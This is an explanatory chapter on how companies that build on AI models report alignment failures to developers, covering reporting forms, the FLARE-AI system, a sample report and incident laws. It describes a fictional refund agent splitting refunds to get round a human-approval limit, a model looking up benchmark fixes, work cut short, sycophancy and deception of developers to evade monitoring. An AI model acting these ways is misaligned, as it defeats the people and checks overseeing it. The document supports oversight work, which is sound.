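The most direct way for a team to report a finding is to tell someone it already knows at the developer. Large customers often have an account manager there, and some test models before release, as Cognition did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Early testing is especially useful because the developer can still change or delay the model. A team that only signed up for API access will usually have neither an account manager nor early access.

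The other routes are open to more people, but they are hard to find and choose between. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, which adds to the confusion.

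The shop has no obvious form for reporting its finding. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have forms for security reports, some of which come with a bounty for valid findings, but these mostly cover vulnerabilities, such as a way to steal a model's weights. A split refund involves no attacker, so it would probably be out of scope. OpenAI has a separate form for content that violates its policies, but a polite message about a refund doesn't violate any. Anthropic also runs a bounty for model safety, but Longpre and colleagues describe it as invitation-only.

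A public post is quick and needs no form, but it may not reach the company that trained the model. After Crane's post about PocketOS, Railway changed its API, but neither company's account mentions whether Anthropic examined the trace. A report to an incident database may not reach the developer either. The AI Incident Database mainly collects cases that have appeared in the news and isn't set up to negotiate a fix with a developer.

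Coordinators help people who find vulnerabilities notify every affected company. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long done this for software. It also accepts reports about AI, though few AI researchers seem to know this.

The 12 systems also collect very different information. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's version and the access route, because people use models such as Claude through a website, an API and other companies' products. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.

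### One form, several recipients

If a flaw affects several models, the person who finds it may have to fill in a different form for each developer. This is a common problem because, as Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) points out, a flaw in one system is often present in others too. That proposal called for standard reports and a centre to pass them on. FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built, puts part of the proposal into practice:

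1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone exploit it maliciously, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the last answer is yes, FLARE-AI refers the reporter to specialised authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
2. The form shows only the questions that apply. Six are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
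3. The software turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read.
4. It suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw. The reporter can change the list, or just download the file.
5. The software sends the report to the chosen recipients by email or through an API.

FLARE-AI accepts any undesirable behaviour, so the shop could report split refunds even if nobody has lost money.

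It is not yet clear how much people use FLARE-AI. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced it on July 1 as a live demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. For the others, it produced a file and a list of addressees, so the reporter had to write only one report but still had to send it to each addressee. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes to future work.

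One of its connections is to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC experts will review each report and, if it seems warranted, arrange disclosure to the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. This would especially help a small company, because a developer may give more attention to CERT/CC than to an unknown customer.

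Easier reporting could also overwhelm the people who receive the reports. In WIRED's *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026), Rumman Chowdhury, head of the company Humane Intelligence, warns that reporting schemes can attract a very large number of reports, many of them not serious. She adds that the schemes need the backing of credible organisations. In June 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for AI flaw reports and maintain a central database. The database would add credibility, but someone would still have to sort the reports.

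### A report on the split refunds

A developer with thousands of reports will probably start with those it can check quickly. The table gives a fictional example of a report from the shop, continuing the earlier case in which the new model splits refunds only when the refund tool returns a terse error.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The new model, with the exact version identifier recorded in the traces |
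| Access route | The developer's own API, ordinary retention terms; identifiers of 50 affected requests attached |
| Settings | Default temperature, medium reasoning effort; full reasoning not available to the shop |
| Scaffold | One agent with an order lookup and a refund tool; no memory and no other models |
| Expected behaviour | Pass any refund above $100 to a human, as the instructions require |
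| Observed behaviour | After the error "amount above limit", the agent issues two smaller refunds that add up to the full amount |
| Smallest failing case | The refund rule, two tool definitions, a request to refund $140 boots, the rejected tool call and the error; fails in 13 of 50 fresh runs |
| Rate in use | 50 of 10,000 conversations in November; 50 of the 210 in which the agent received this error |
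| Comparison, same starting point | New model 12 of 50; previous model 1 of 50; another lab's model 6 of 50 |
| Effect of the scaffold | With an error that adds "ask a human to approve this refund", the new model fails in 0 of 50 |
| Does the model know the rule? | Asked directly, it answers in 46 of 50 copies that two $70 refunds would break the rule |
| Severity | Low at this shop: about $7,000 paid without approval, all for genuine returns. Possibly high where a similar limit protects larger payments |
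| Redactions | Names, addresses and order numbers replaced; amounts and order of events unchanged; failure rate checked again afterwards |
| Disclosure | Not public; the shop has reworded the error in its own product |

The shop can use the 0.5% rate to estimate how often its own customers are affected. The 24% rate is more useful to the developer, because another company's tools might return such errors ten times as often. A report that gave only the 0.5% rate could make the behaviour seem rarer than it is in the situations that cause it.

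Reporting forms don't necessarily encourage this precision. The example report that Longpre and colleagues publish gives the flaw's prevalence only as "uncommon". Their format has optional fields for statistics and steps to reproduce the flaw, and the shop should use both.

The developer can use the request identifiers to look up the original conversations, but only while it still has them. Under ordinary API terms, the shop would have to report within about 30 days. If the shop had zero data retention, the report itself would have to contain everything the developer needs.

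The answers to the direct question are the best evidence that this is an alignment failure and not a misunderstanding of the rule. They aren't conclusive, because a model can state a rule correctly and still overlook it during a task. The other lab's model failed less often than the new model, but often enough that the shop should send that lab a copy.

The shop should keep a few variations of the test to itself, such as one with a limit on discounts instead of refunds. If the developer trains the next model on the reported case, that model may learn to handle refund errors without becoming more careful about limits in general. The shop could then use the unreported variations to check whether this has happened.

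### What the law requires

As of December 2026, laws on AI incidents generally don't require such reports to be made public, because they mostly cover much more serious events and apply to other companies.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Time limit | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | At most 15 days in most cases | Mostly not until December 2027 or August 2028 |
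| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |

Article 73 is the most likely to affect an application team. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, from its deployer, which uses it. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another lab's model and sells it to employers, the company is normally the provider of a high-risk system, and the employers are its deployers. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably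 did. The outer limit is 15 days from when the provider learns of the incident, or in some cases from when the deployer does.

A serious incident is one that leads to harm such as a person's death or serious damage to their health. The shop's refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, and a split refund would not be a serious incident.

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that if a deployer can't reach the provider, or the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. This helps ensure that the authorities hear about the incident. But the provider here is the company that sells the recruitment tool, so the lab that trained the underlying model may still not hear about it. The deployer would have to contact the lab only if the lab were also the provider of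 the high-risk system.

These duties have little practical effect so far. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed most obligations for high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the obligations White & Case lists, but it also concerns only high-risk systems. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the obligations of providers and deployers start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for systems built into other products.

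Article 55 requires model developers to tell the AI Office about serious incidents involving their most powerful general-purpose models. This gives developers a reason to want reports from their customers, but it doesn't oblige customers to send any.

The two American laws apply to frontier developers, which are those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An application team that only buys access to a model is not one. The text of SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

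- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

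Only the last of these can apply before any harm occurs, and it covers deception of the developer, not of a shop or its customers. The deletion at PocketOS would fall far short of all four. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report after they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe one has. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

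Both states let members of the public report critical safety incidents. The agencies must review what developers submit but can ignore reports from the public. Both laws also require frontier developers, when they release a new model, to publish a way for people to contact them. This may be more useful to the shoe shop, although neither law requires the developer to reply.

None of these rules requires an application team, in that role, to tell the model developer about an alignment failure. Unless a contract with the developer requires it, the team can decide whether to report the failure.

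### Why a team might keep quiet

The shop can stop the split refunds by adding a few words to an error message, which might take ten minutes. To report the problem to the developer, it has to run hundreds of tests, remove personal data and perhaps ask a lawyer to check the report. Most of the benefit then goes to the developer's other customers, some of which may compete with the shop.

The quick fix also removes the evidence, because the failure disappears from the shop's traces once the new error message is in place. Other customers still have the problem, and the developer sees even fewer examples of it. So the team should save some failing cases before it changes anything, even if it hasn't decided whether to report them.

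Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle for a bank or a hospital. A company that has arranged for the developer not to keep its conversations would have to send the developer one to report a failure. Reducing the conversation to the smallest case that still fails can help, since that case needn't contain a real customer's words, but some failures may depend on the details the company has to remove.

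A report could also be used against the team that wrote it. If the shop records in December that its agent evades payment limits and a customer loses money in January, the customer's lawyer could cite the report to argue that the shop knew about the risk. Having no record would be a poor defence for a company that should have checked, but a cautious lawyer may still advise writing down no more than necessary.

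Teams may also worry about embarrassing themselves or their supplier. When Anthropic described Claude's unintended actions on real websites, it withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request. An application team has chosen the model and sold it to customers in its own product, so it has more to lose from publicity than those organisations did. It may also depend on the developer for early access, a discount or a higher usage limit. There is little direct evidence that developers punish critical customers, but a team could reasonably hesitate even if no one threatens it.

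Outside researchers face additional legal risks. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a proposal for AI flaw disclosure, lists the lack of legal protection for independent evaluators and the lack of a reporting culture among the main obstacles. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, quotes a warning that broad readings of a provider's terms of service can deter people from looking for flaws, because the terms may prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection. This is less of a problem for a team that finds a failure in its own product during normal use, but it could matter if the team then runs thousands of automated tests to study the failure.

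Some companies have a commercial reason to publish their findings. Cursor and Cognition sell tools to engineers, so a detailed account of how models misbehave also advertises their expertise. A shoe shop gains no customers by reporting that its refund agent evades limits, so public reports will probably continue to come mostly from companies that make developer tools.

### What developers have done with reports

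Developers sometimes change a model because of what users notice. The clearest case is GPT-4o's sycophantic update, an alignment failure that led OpenAI, after user feedback, to change both the model in use and its tests for later models. But millions of people were using the update in OpenAI's own product, so the company didn't depend on any single report.

In a second case, users complained in August and early September 2025 that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced this to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window, affecting about 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

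Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited the company's engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on its live systems. The case is good evidence that users can notice a change that a lab's tests miss, and that a lab will change its tests as a result. It isn't evidence that users can detect misalignment, because nothing was wrong with the model's training.

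The case also illustrates why a report should include how the team accessed the model. The bugs affected different hardware platforms at different rates, which made the complaints look inconsistent. Ten complaints that gave the model, platform, time and request identifier would have been much more useful than a hundred complaints that "Claude got worse".

In the third case, SWE-bench's maintainers changed the benchmark. Cursor's audit found Claude Opus 4.8 looking up fixes in the later version history, but Jain notes that the maintainers had already removed that history and did further clean-up in early 2026. Both changes came before Cursor published its audit, so the audit probably didn't prompt them. Jain also mentions a 2025 Meta report on leaked benchmark answers, but doesn't connect it to the changes.

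The maintainers' fix helped only people who downloaded the new version, which Cursor had not done. Even with the fix, models could still find answers on the web. The fix also changed what the benchmark measures without changing how any model behaves.

None of these cases shows an application team's evaluation leading to a retrained model. Cognition's discovery that Sonnet 4.5 cut work short comes closest, because the behaviour had largely disappeared by Claude Opus 4.5. But Anthropic had also seen the problem in its own runs, and no public account establishes whether Cognition's report influenced the newer model's training.

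Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, so a successful report could leave no public trace. The lack of a trace therefore doesn't mean that developers ignore reports. Developers could make the effect of reports easier to judge by listing in each system card which external findings led to a new test or a change in training. This would also give teams a better reason to spend time on the next report.

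### Public conversations in place of private logs

If a company can't share its traces, public conversations may provide some of the same information. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) in return for permission to publish the anonymised transcripts.

For each of three GPT-5-series models, the researchers randomly sampled 100,000 of these conversations and had the model rewrite the last reply. They then used their usual judges to estimate how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur in ChatGPT. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private conversations. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical estimate from WildChat might be about 4 or 24, and one from the private data about 6 or 18.

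WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is weak evidence for any single comparison, but it gives outside researchers some idea of which problems deserve a closer look. Encouragingly, the conversations were informative even though they were with much older models. But because they came from ChatGPT users, they may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other labs' models.

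The result covers only ordinary chat, because WildChat contains no refund tools or payment limits. Williams and colleagues call for newer public datasets with more tool use, which application teams are well placed to supply. The shop could ask customers for permission to publish anonymised conversations along with the tool calls. The sample might not be representative, though, because a customer still waiting for a refund has little reason to agree without an incentive like the free chatbot access that WildChat's users received.
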